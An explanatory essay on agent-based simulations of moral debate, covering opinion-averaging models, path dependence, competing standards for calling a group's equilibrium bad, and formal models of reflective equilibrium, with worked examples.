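# Agent-based models of collective moral deliberation and how they can settle into bad equilibria

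## What an agent-based model of moral debate is

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals, called agents. Each agent has a state and rules for changing it, and the simulation records what the group does. Social scientists developed the method in the 1970s and 80s to study segregation and cooperation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), and philosophers later adopted it. In a model of moral deliberation, the state is a moral view, such as how strongly a person supports capital punishment. The agents may stand for citizens, members of an ethics committee or AI systems. They influence one another's views by fixed rules, and the group may move towards agreement, split into camps or keep shifting for as long as the program runs.

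Much of the interest in these models is in bad equilibria. In a bad equilibrium, a group settles into a view, or a spread of views, that scores worse than another it could have reached, and stays there. Anyone who uses the term should state in advance what counts as "worse", which is hard when the dispute is itself about morality.

### The four parts of a model

A modeller must decide what an agent holds, how it updates, which agents meet and when the run stops. The simulation's results depend entirely on those decisions and, often, on random numbers.

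An agent's opinion is usually very simple. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists the common formats as a yes or no, a five-point survey scale, or any point between 0 and 1. *Agent-based Social Psychology* (2010), which models people debating moral issues, instead gives each agent five numbers, the weights it places on five basic moral concerns. The model scales every agent's five numbers to the same overall length so that no agent counts as more moral than another. Traditional models have mostly not used full written opinions, but agents built on language models (AI systems that produce text) can hold and respond to them.

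The update rule determines how an agent's view changes after it reflects or meets others. An agent might move part of the way towards the views it hears, copy one of them, or adopt the majority view among its contacts. The format of the views limits which rules are possible. For example, agents with yes-or-no views cannot move part of the way, because there is no position between yes and no.

The network is the pattern of who can observe or influence whom. Influence may run only one way, as from a columnist to readers. How much the network matters depends on the update rule. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which agents adopt the majority view among their contacts. The group agrees if everybody hears everybody, but if each agent hears only a small neighbourhood, whole regions can hold opposite views indefinitely, since each person already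 sides with the majority nearby.

The rule for when a model stops can matter a good deal. *Wisdom of the crowd*, an interactive simulation with 300 agents, stops once their opinions are nearly the same. In a debate format from *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two language models take turns giving a moral verdict with reasons, and the debate ends as soon as their verdicts match. They are instructed to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus, but a pair that agrees in the first round never has to defend its reasons.

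### Three people who average their views

The simplest model with all four parts is repeated averaging. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed it in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. The social psychologist French had published a special case in 1956. French wanted a mathematical measure of social power, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017).

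Each agent holds a number. In every round each agent replaces its number with a weighted average of the numbers it can see, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is the view of agent j in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight agent i gives to agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The weights also define the network, since wᵢⱼ = 0 means agent i does not hear agent j. All agents update at the same time, and the weights never change.

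Now take three people. Anna, Ben and Carl hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale of support for some practice, where 0 is total opposition and 1 is total support. All three, Anna included, give Anna's view weight 0.6 and the other two views 0.2 each. After one round everybody holds

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40

and further averaging changes nothing, because they all hold the same number. If they weigh the three views equally instead, they agree on (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.53. For a committee that permits whatever gets more than 0.5, that is the difference between a ban and a permission.

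Nothing about the practice changed between the two runs, and nobody offered a reason in either. The agreement at 0.40 reflects Anna's influence rather than merit, because the rule has no term for merit. A modeller could choose weights to represent merit, by assuming that the others defer to Anna because she reasons well, but the arithmetic would be the same if they deferred to her because she was rich or loud.

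Influence doesn't have to come from esteem, either. Suppose the three sit in a row, each hears only their immediate neighbours, and each takes a plain average of their own view and whatever they hear. The *Tutorial* shows that, in the long run, the middle person's starting view counts for 3/7 of the final agreement and each outer person's for 2/7. The group approaches 0.53 with Ben in the middle, 0.49 with Anna there, and 0.59 with Carl. Changing seats can therefore move the group across the midpoint, even though nobody respects anybody more than before. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) gives the general principle that an agent has influence because others listen to it, and has more if those listeners are influential themselves.

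The row also shows why the run needs a stopping rule. With Ben in the middle, the gap between Anna and Carl halves every round, from 0.7 to 0.35 to 0.175, but never closes completely. A program might reasonably stop after seven rounds, when the gap is below 0.01.

Repeated averaging always ends in consensus if each agent gives its own view some weight and at least one agent's influence reaches everyone else, directly or through others. Real groups often don't reach consensus, and as early as 1964 Robert Abelson, who built some of the first such models, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a lasting split. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) attributes this problem to averaging itself. Under that rule, the further a view is from an agent's own, the more it shifts that agent's opinion, so one person who moves far enough can bring a whole connected group to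 any position. This is implausible because people tend to dismiss outlandish views.

### Equilibrium, path dependence and homophily

A group is in equilibrium when the model's rules no longer change its state, or when it returns to that state after small disturbances. Under averaging, a unanimous view meets only the first condition. Three people who all hold 0.40 stay at 0.40, as they would at 0.05 or 0.95. If Anna, whose weight is 0.6, then moves from 0.40 to 0.50, the group settles at 0.46 instead of returning to 0.40.

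A group can reach equilibrium without agreeing. If Anna and Carl never change their views while Ben weighs all three views equally, Ben ends up halfway between them, and the group stays at 0.2, 0.55 and 0.9. Some groups never reach equilibrium. For example, two people who each fully adopt the other's view will swap views forever.

Philosophers also use "equilibrium" in another sense. Reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term, is a fit between one person's general principles and that person's judgements about cases. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong but approves of lying to a murderer at the door has not reached it. A group can reach equilibrium without its members having this fit, and members who have it may lose it along the way. Anna's principles and judgements may fit perfectly at 0.2, but she still moves to 0.40 because she averages. A whole group may rest at 0.40 while every member's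 principles contradict their verdicts. The averaging model cannot represent reflective equilibrium, since an agent that holds a single number has no principles for its judgements to fit. Formal models of reflective equilibrium need more than a single number for each agent.

When agents average with fixed weights, the starting views and the weights fully determine the final state. Many other models show path dependence, which means that the final state depends on early or accidental events. A small change to the update rule is enough to produce it. In one of the illustrative models that Flache and colleagues set out, the program picks an agent at random, lets it hear one other agent, and moves it towards that agent's view only if the two views are close enough. Suppose "close enough" means a gap of at most 0.45, and the listener moves halfway. Ben, at 0.5, can be influenced by both Anna and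 Carl, who are too far apart to influence each other. If Ben listens first, the outcome depends on whom he hears, even with the same people, starting views and rule. If he hears Anna, he moves to 0.35, which is 0.55 away from Carl and too far for them to influence each other. Anna and Ben then draw together somewhere between 0.2 and 0.35, and Carl stays alone at 0.9. If Ben hears Carl instead, he moves to 0.7, too far from Anna for them to influence each other, and the majority now supports the practice.

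Philosophers of science worry about a larger version of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if an early and misleading idea spreads too fast through a research community, scientists may settle on it and stop looking for a better one.

The threshold that cut Ben off from Carl is one way to model homophily, the tendency to interact with, or be influenced by, people like oneself. Schools, neighbourhoods and workplaces bring similar people together. People also like those who resemble them and are more open to what they say. A modeller may represent both with the same line of code, but they are different problems outside the simulation. Mixed seating changes who meets whom, but it may not help a listener who discounts strangers. The outcome depends greatly on the strength of the bias. When Flache and colleagues ran the model with 100 agents, random views between 0 and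 1, and a threshold of 0.15, the population split into clusters that no longer influenced one another. With a wide enough threshold, the group reaches consensus, much as it does under plain averaging.

### Why moral debate is harder to model than factual debate

Averaging looks much better when the question has a factual answer. If 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 were estimates of the share of released prisoners who reoffend, one could count and see whether 0.40 or 0.53 was closer. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Jackson and Golub (2020) suppose that each agent starts with an independent, noisy estimate of some true quantity. They show that a growing group that averages will arrive at the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero as the group grows. A group in which everyone gives Anna a weight of 0.6 fails at any size, because her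 error never averages out.

The parties to a moral dispute do not agree on whether a practice deserves support or on how to find out. Moral realists say there is a right answer anyway, and they may be correct, but a modeller who scores a run against a particular answer still takes a side in the dispute.

Some models include a standard for judging a group's decisions. In *Good Decisions or Bad Outcomes?*, Shugars (2020) simulates groups that trade reasons about value-laden policies, where the worth of each policy depends on which others the group adopts. Polarised groups were surprisingly good at finding the best policies, though "best" here means best by the values that the model assigns. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) notes that studies of debate among language models typically emphasise factual correctness over moral dynamics.

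Another difficulty is that people may change what they care about as well as what they believe. *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2018) separates the two. Each agent has a list of facts that it believes or does not believe, and each fact has a value between −1 and 1 for how strongly it counts for or against a policy. The agent's attitude is the sum of the values of the facts it believes. Argument changes the beliefs, while the values stay fixed and, for most of the paper, are the same for every agent. Banisch and Olbrich acknowledge that people's attitudes may often change because a fact comes to mean something different to them, or to matter more or less.

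That leaves out changes in values. Suppose somebody believes that a way of farming keeps food cheap, which they value at +0.5, and that it causes animals pain, which they value at −0.2. Their attitude is +0.3. If they come to value the pain at −0.9, their attitude drops to −0.4, although they have learned no new facts. Modelling this requires a rule for how values change, and modellers have much less to base that rule on. Evidence about prices can correct a false belief about prices, but people do not agree on what would correct a value of −0.2. Worse, if values can change, the standard by which the agents judge the outcome can change too, so a group may end up content with a state that every member would have condemned at the start.

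### Where the models came from and what they can establish

Agent-based models of moral debate have roots in several fields. Opinion dynamics, the study of how views spread and settle, grew out of French's and DeGroot's averaging models and physicists' models of the 1970s. Starnini and colleagues describe its rise from a fringe interest to an active field of physics. Sociologists contributed models of norms and of collective action, in which people join in once enough others have. In philosophy, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman trace the use of simulation to Patrick Grim and colleagues and to Brian Skyrms, whose work on deliberation and the social contract began to appear in 1990. Formal ethics draws on that tradition. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, date the use of language models as simulated people to a 2023 experiment in an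 artificial world resembling the game The Sims, and since 2025 researchers have had language models debate moral dilemmas with one another.

A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a certain outcome. In the three-person example, unequal influence is enough to bring the group to 0.40. But a real committee that ended at 0.40 may not have had a member like Anna, since Carl may have learned something instead. Larooij and Törnberg make the general point that these models give sufficient explanations but not necessary ones, because several different mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

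Philosophers disagree about how useful that is. In 2021 Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argued that simulations, like thought experiments, can show that something is possible without any data, and that they do this better than thought experiments when many people interact. Writing about models of science, Frey and Šešelja argue in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that even to show how something could possibly happen, a modeller must first test whether the result is robust, meaning that it survives changes to the model. The three-person example passes that test only in part. Under averaging, the agreement tracks influence whatever the weights. But whether people agree at all depends on the rule, and agreement can disappear once they ignore views more than 0.45 from their own.

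The right test for a model also depends on its use. Michelini and Šešelja (2026), in *Epistemology of Agent-Based Modeling*, distinguish exploration, explanation and prediction, and argue that each calls for its own standards. The record is weakest for prediction. Flache and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the literature could not yet offer reliable predictions for concrete cases, partly because very slight changes in the assumptions can greatly change the results. Language models make the agents more lifelike but don't solve this problem, and they add another because their outputs are hard to explain. In many of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, the only test was whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable, which is a much weaker test than comparing it with human data.

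## Deciding what counts as a bad outcome

A modeller has to choose how to score the group before looking for bad equilibria. Agreement is the easiest thing to score, but there are at least six alternatives. Each measure rests on its own assumptions about morality, and they often give the same group conflicting scores.

### Six standards and what they assume

If a question has a correct answer, the modeller can put it into the program, hide it from the agents and measure how far off they end up. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) does this in a mathematical model of people who learn from an AI adviser, where everybody is estimating the same unknown number. The modeller must still choose between measuring the error of the group's average and the average error of its members. Suppose the right answer for Anna, Ben and Carl is 0.5, and their starting views are 0.2, 0.5 and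 0.9. The group's average is off by only 0.03, but the members are off by 0.23 on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel only in the group's average. Judging outcomes by error assumes that there is a right answer and that the modeller may stipulate it. Qiu and colleagues don't apply this standard to every belief. They call geocentrism false but support for slavery harmful, because they treat the second as a matter without objective truth. A moral realist would reply that support for slavery is false too.

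A modeller can count harm, or the moral problems a group leaves unsolved, without stipulating a moral truth, but still has to decide who can be harmed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading. Chickens, of which people slaughter some 200 million a day, cannot do that, and engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain. Such victims would usually not be agents in a simulation, so a score computed only from the agents' opinions leaves them out. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Most see nothing wrong with families having shrunk since the 19th century, but a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, may see an enormous loss, because the United States would now have over a billion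 people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four.

The modeller can also measure the gap between what people privately believe and the rule they publicly uphold. This measure suits unpopular norms. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005), for example, simulates a norm that a few fanatics support and the vast majority opposes. A modeller who uses this measure assumes that private convictions have more authority than public conduct.

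A fourth option is to score the group's decisions rather than its members' opinions, using a value that the modeller assigns to each policy. In Shugars's model of groups that choose policies, limits on the agents' cognitive capacity could significantly reduce a group's ability to decide well, but opposing factions seemed to soften the effect. A modeller who scored those groups by agreement would count the factions as a flaw, even though they seemed to help.

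A modeller can measure loss of diversity without making value judgements, by comparing the agents' views with one another. Qiu and colleagues use this measure in simulations where language models discuss contested claims, such as the claim that population decline is good for future generations. But a fall in diversity can be good or bad, since it happens whether a group abandons its support for slavery or its support for abolition. Diversity can also mean different things, and Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2013) distinguish ten senses of the word in *Measures of Polarization and Diversity*. For example, a group with views split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and a group split evenly between 0 and 1 both have two equal camps, but the average distance between two randomly chosen members is 0.1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

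Finally, a consensus may be bad because it would dissolve if everyone had full information. In Banisch and Olbrich's model, an agent's attitude is the sum of the values it gives to the facts it believes, so a modeller can test for this by making every agent believe every fact. Suppose all the agents know that a farming method keeps food cheap and value this at +0.5, but none knows that the method poisons a river. They all support it. If half of them would value the poisoning at −0.2 and the rest at −0.9, learning about it would leave the first half in favour at +0.3 and the second half opposed at −0.4.

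That test assumes that the list of facts is complete and that learning them doesn't change people's values. Some philosophical versions idealise much more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt*, object that this lets people's hypothetical views override their actual ones and treats their disagreements as noise.

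### One hundred people and a punishment

Suppose a community of 100 people practises a harsh punishment. Ninety privately reject it and ten favour it, but all 100 support it in public.

Agreement is the share of people who hold the most common public position. Public diversity is the chance that two people drawn at random (the same person may be drawn twice) have different public positions. If a share p publicly supports the punishment, that chance is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which runs from 0 to 0.5. The private-public gap is the share of people whose public position differs from their private one. The table gives these scores for the community's present state and three others it might reach, depending on the model's update rule.

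| State of the community | Agreement | Public diversity | Private-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present: all support it in public, 90 insincerely | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Frank: everyone says what they think | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reversed: all reject it in public, 10 insincerely | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Converted: all support it in public, and the 90 now believe in it | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

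The present state has a perfect score on agreement, which would fall if people spoke frankly. It has the worst possible score on public diversity and nearly the worst on the gap. Agreement and public diversity are each the same in the present state and the reversed one, even though the community upholds the punishment in one and condemns it in the other, because neither formula takes the punishment into account.

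The converted state is the most awkward for anyone who relies on the gap, because the gap is zero even though the community punishes people exactly as before. Forethought's essay gives a real example of such a conversion. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Whether or not one welcomes that change, conviction followed outward conformity. A modeller therefore needs a standard that concerns the rule itself, such as harm or the quality of the decision, to distinguish a community that has dropped a cruel rule from one that has come to approve of it.

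It also matters that the modeller compares each person's public view with their private one. If 45 people hide their opposition and 45 others hide their support, the public and private totals match even though 90 people are pretending.

### Whether people would converge on the right view

Agreement would be a better standard if people who reasoned well tended to reach the same, correct view. Lasting disagreement would then suggest that some of them had reasoned badly or lacked information. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that good reasoning would lead to such agreement. They ask whether there will be widespread, accurate and motivating convergence, meaning that most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and care enough to pursue it. They are writing about the very long run, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available,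 so even small moral errors would lose a lot of value.

They grant that people today agree on the value of many things, such as health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. Their aims could diverge once technology lets each pursue their ultimate goal directly. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

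The main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. Suppose moral realism is true, so that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to strike most people as weird, even alien. If moral beliefs motivate by their nature, people may avoid learning a truth that would make them act against their own interests. If moral beliefs need not motivate, people may accept the truth without changing how they act, like someone who agrees that they ought to give to charity but doesn't.

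Now suppose there are no such facts. On the simplest anti-realist view they consider, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. Since people's preferences already differ, society cannot converge on all of them. A subtler view appeals to what each person would prefer after ideal reflection. But anti-realists have reason to doubt that there is an objectively correct way to reflect. Without one, each person must decide how to resolve inconsistencies, how much to trust intuition over simplicity, and how far to let reflection take them from where they began. Even two people who arrive at classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

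The argument is more persuasive about the far future than about a committee. Two utilitarians who would fill distant galaxies with different kinds of bliss can still agree to abolish a punishment. The realist half also depends on a conjecture about how far the true morality is from common sense, since people would have less reason to resist a morality close to it. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggested that a few people who sincerely seek the good might slowly persuade everyone else. Moorhouse replied that worse views may spread more easily. An agent-based model could make that disagreement precise by giving each view one number for its merit and another for how readily people adopt it, though the modeller would still have to decide how the two are related.

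Even people who would converge under good conditions may never get those conditions. Forethought's essay calls the obstacles "blockers". Humanity might go extinct, or competition might shape the future instead of deliberate choice. False ideas about non-moral matters might spread because they are catchy. An early lock-in might rule out the best futures before people have worked out what they want.

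Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. A minority, perhaps a tiny one, might reach the right view, care about it and bargain with everybody else. For example, people with conventional ideals could keep the Milky Way while total utilitarians settled the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. This works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources. Threats could also ruin it, since one group might extort another by threatening to create what the other most abhors. Trade could also be blocked if very few people hold power, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. Even a modeller who believes in a right answer therefore need not score a group by agreement, because a divided group that bargains well might do better than a united one that is wrong.

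This leaves open what to compare an outcome with. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be, but in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* Moorhouse noted that a future with a tiny fraction of the best achievable value could still be wildly better than the present. A reader there argued that, since society will probably miss the ideal, it may do better to keep improving the region it is in. Similarly, in a simulation, nearly every equilibrium is bad compared with the best state imaginable, so modellers who call an equilibrium bad should name the reachable state they are comparing it with.

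### Disagreement as the normal case

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will converge but would count accurate convergence as a great success. Leibo and colleagues think convergence is the wrong aim. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would end up with one set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which can be replaced to produce a different but consistent geometry. Allison Duettmann had given a similar warning in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), a post that allows for as many reflective equilibria as there are individuals.

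If disagreement is permanent, the practical question is how people can live together. Leibo and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, rather than shared values, hold societies together. They add that the pursuit of one true view can become coercive, because it discredits anyone who doesn't fit. A modeller who took this approach would look at whether conflicts turn violent or one faction gains power over the rest, and would no longer count disagreement itself as a defect.

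Leibo and colleagues note that many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. That is a good reason not to assume that people's views would converge, but it doesn't show what people would think under much better conditions than anyone has had. A peaceful society may also be cruel. Leibo and colleagues observe that a society can function while many of its members only act as if they agree with its rules, and they list coercion and inertia among the things that can keep it stable. For example, the 100 people who all publicly support the punishment have no open conflict to manage. Leibo and colleagues do defend widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. They treat these as practical protections for pluralism rather than timeless truths, but a modeller who adopts them has still put a moral standard into the program.

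### A fair process as the standard

One could also judge how a group reached its decision. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (Peter, 2008) argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a process that gives people a fair part in both the decision and the inquiry behind it, without any independent test of the outcome. Peter argues that people reasonably disagree about which state of society is best, and that respecting them means letting them take part in judging it. Deliberation also helps them find out what their problems and options are, so nobody can specify the ideal outcome beforehand.

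David Estlund had already raised a difficulty for purely procedural views in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*. If fairness were all that mattered, he observes, people could settle their disputes by flipping a coin. They could also debate first and then draw at random from every option that somebody still supported. Most people would think that a waste of the debate, which suggests that they expect debate to improve decisions. Estlund therefore wants a procedure that is fair and also tends to find better answers, as a criminal trial tends to convict the guilty without guaranteeing it. On this view, a decision can be mistaken and still be legitimate. Peter objects that once there is an independent correct answer, persistent dissent looks like error, even though it may be helping people understand the question.

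On the procedural view, the program has to record how the community reached its final state as well as the state itself, because the same state can have different histories. The 90 opponents of the punishment may keep quiet because their neighbours attack anyone who speaks up. Or the community may have adopted the punishment years ago in a fair vote, and most people have since changed their minds but publicly uphold the rule out of respect for the vote until they can hold another. All three scores in the table are the same in both cases, but a proceduralist would object only to the first.

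MacAskill's later proposal, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), draws on both outcomes and procedures. *Viatopia* recommends aiming for a society that can steer itself well, keeps many options open, and deliberates so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill contrasts this with designing a utopia and with fixing urgent problems one by one. In a simulation, it would mean scoring a state partly by the states the group can reach from it. The modeller would still need some standard for judging which of those states are good.

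### The modeller's own values

A critic may say, with some justification, that the modeller's morality decides the result in every case. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral ethical principles always carry assumptions from a particular moral tradition. Forethought's essay similarly argues that people who grew up with modern Western values will naturally find that values have improved over time, because they judge the past by those values.

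A modeller can't avoid choosing a standard, since even counting how many agents agree treats agreement as what matters. But the modeller can state the standards before running the program, which prevents choosing them afterwards to suit the results, and can then vary them and report the results together. Work on polarisation provides a precedent. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues separate nine phenomena called polarisation, suggest a measure for each, and use the distinctions to evaluate three major families of models.

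Reporting the standards together can show how much a verdict depends on them. In the table, the present state is never better than the reversed state and is worse on the gap, so those three measures alone give no reason to prefer it. The comparison with the frank state is less clear, because the frank state has somewhat less agreement. Suppose a modeller gives agreement a weight w and sincerity, meaning 1 minus the gap, the remaining weight 1 − w. The present state then scores w + 0.1(1 − w), and the frank state scores 0.9w + (1 − w). The present state scores higher only if w is above 0.9. A modeller could hold that agreement matters more than nine times as much as sincerity, but would have to state that weighting explicitly.

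The critic is right that someone still has to decide which standards to include. A supporter of the punishment may believe that it prevents murders, and would therefore see abolition as the harmful outcome. Reweighting agreement, diversity and sincerity cannot account for that belief. The modeller would have to add harm as a standard and run the comparison with both estimates of the punishment's effect.

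## Modelling how people fit principles to cases

Models of reflective equilibrium represent the thinking behind people's moral judgements, which repeated averaging leaves out. Someone who defends a harsh punishment and someone who condemns it may both have thought hard about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that judgements alone may not be enough, because they can reflect accidents of history and personality. Rawls proposed checking judgements against general principles and revising either where they clash.

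Two main formal models describe how people fit principles to cases. In one, the agent reconsiders its whole view at every step. In the other, it judges cases one at a time and never revisits earlier judgments.

### Weighing a theory against existing judgements

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) start with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. The agent's commitments are the sentences it currently accepts. Its theory is a set of principles, also drawn from the list, that imply other sentences. The commitments may contradict one another in ways the agent hasn't noticed, but the theory must be consistent.

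The agent scores each combination of theory and commitments:

score = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account is how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity rewards a theory that has few principles and many implications. Faithfulness is how far the agent has kept its initial commitments. The weights a, s and f add up to 1, and each of the three measures equals 1 − x², where x is a penalty:

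- For account, x is the number of commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication on which the agent has no view, divided by the number of sentences on the list.
- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, principles included.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments that the agent has denied or dropped, divided by the number of sentences on the list.

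The agent first holds its commitments fixed and picks the highest-scoring theory. Then it holds that theory fixed and picks the highest-scoring commitments. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. The process always ends, because no step lowers the score and the number of combinations is finite.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example that is small enough to check by hand. It has four sentences:

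- A: A judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages.
- B: A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- C: A bystander must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
- D: One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The principle D implies A and C but contradicts B, the view that the bystander may divert the trolley. The agent starts committed to A, B and C. It gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. A theory that just lists A, B and C scores 0.91. D alone scores 0.94 despite contradicting B, because it is so much simpler, so the agent adopts D. It then reconsiders its commitments. Keeping B alongside D would score 0.97 and rejecting B scores 0.99, so the agent rejects B and makes no further changes.

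That result depends on the weights. If account has a weight of 0.70 and systematicity only 0.20, the list of three judgements scores higher than D at the first step, and the agent ends up keeping B and rejecting D. This second agent is also stuck in a state that is worse by its own standard, because its final score is 0.95 and it would score 0.99 if it accepted D and rejected B. To get there, it would have to change its theory and its commitments together, but the procedure changes only one at a time. The score has no term for whether diverting the trolley is right, so it can't show whether the move would be a moral improvement.

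Getting stuck like this seems to be uncommon in small examples. Beisbart and colleagues ran the procedure from 500 random sets of commitments about seven sentences, and 95% of the runs ended in a state with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights instead, 88% did. However, more than one state can have the highest score. In one of their examples, the agent starts with five commitments, and two theories that contradict each other each cover three of them. The starting commitments give the agent no reason to prefer either theory, so the program picks one at random, and the same agent can end up with either of two opposed views.

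Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative because people keep the prejudices they began with. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. In the trolley example, once D is in place, the agent would hold on to B only if faithfulness weighed more than account. The method therefore need not be conservative, but the modeller has to choose how conservative people are, and there is no agreed way to do that.

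### Judging one case at a time

Few people compare every possible theory with every possible set of judgements. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model someone who thinks of new cases along the way, as philosophers do with thought experiments. The model represents each case as a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features in which another case can differ from the central case and still fall under the principle.

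Take the question of when a lie is acceptable, and suppose that four features matter:

1. Would the person deceived approve of the lie afterwards?
2. Is the lie a small one?
3. Does it protect someone from harm?
4. Is the liar's motive unselfish?

The principle with centre YYYY and tolerance 0.25 covers every case that differs from YYYY in at most one of the four features. These cases are YYYY, YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY. Under this principle, a lie is acceptable if at least three of the answers are yes, and unacceptable in the other 11 of the 16 possible cases.

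An agent considers cases one at a time. If it has no intuition about a case, or its intuition agrees with the principle, it applies the principle to accept or reject the case. If its intuition conflicts with the principle, it deliberates. For example, lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding is coded NNYY because the murderer would not approve, the lie is not small, it protects someone, and the motive is unselfish. The lie is unacceptable under the principle, since two features out of four is a difference of 0.5. If the agent still feels strongly that the lie is acceptable, Baumgaertner and Lassiter allow four responses.

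| Strategy | What the agent does | Principle afterwards | Lie to the murderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the intuition | Drops it and follows the principle | YYYY, 0.25 | Rejected |
| Postpone | Sets the case aside, then judges it later without the intuition | YYYY, 0.25, unless other cases have changed it | Rejected, unless the principle has changed |
| Change the tolerance | Raises it just enough to cover the case | YYYY, 0.5 | Accepted |
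| Change the centre | Alters as few features of the centre as possible | NYYY, 0.25 or YNYY, 0.25 | Accepted |

The last two strategies both preserve the intuition but have different side effects. With a tolerance of 0.5, the agent accepts 11 of the 16 cases. One of them, YYNN, is a small, selfish lie that protects nobody and shares no features with the lie to the murderer. Changing the centre keeps the principle strict, but there are two equally small changes to choose from. Agents who choose NYYY and agents who choose YNYY agree about the lie to the murderer but disagree about six of the 16 cases.

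An agent is in reflective equilibrium when it has judged every case, its principle covers everything it accepted, and its principle excludes everything it rejected. Two such states are trivial: accepting every case and rejecting every case. The number of others is

(n − 1) × 2ⁿ

where n is the number of features. There are 2ⁿ possible centres, and each can have n − 1 tolerances that neither empty the principle nor stretch it over every case. With four features that makes 48 equilibria. With the five features that Baumgaertner and Lassiter use in their simulations, it makes 4 × 32 = 128. If all were equally likely, two people would land on the same one by luck less than 1% of the time.

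### How the order of cases can decide the outcome

In this model, an agent may change its principle only in ways that preserve all its past verdicts. If no such change can accommodate an intuition, the agent drops the intuition. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that every agent reaches equilibrium instead of revising forever. The rule also makes the result depend on which cases come up first.

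Suppose Anna and Ben both start with centre YYYY and tolerance 0.25. Both respond to clashes by changing the centre, and their only intuition is that the lie to the murderer is acceptable. Anna happens to consider YYYN first, a small protective lie told for selfish reasons. Her principle covers it, so she accepts it. Then she considers the lie to the murderer, NNYY. It differs from YYYN in three features, so no principle with a tolerance of 0.25 covers both. She can't take back her verdict on YYYN, so she gives up her intuition and concludes that one must not lie to the murderer.

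Ben considers the murderer first. He moves his centre to NYYY or YNYY, accepts the lie, and later rejects YYYN because it is now too far from his centre.

Both end up with coherent views, but Anna has given up her only moral conviction for the sake of a verdict she had no conviction about. Judged by how many of a person's initial intuitions the final view contradicts, hers is a bad equilibrium, because Ben reached a better one from the same start. Anna's intuition might have been wrong, in which case she was lucky to lose it, but we can't tell from coherence which of them is right. Rawls's method was supposed to protect people's views from accidents of personal history, yet here such an accident determines their final views.

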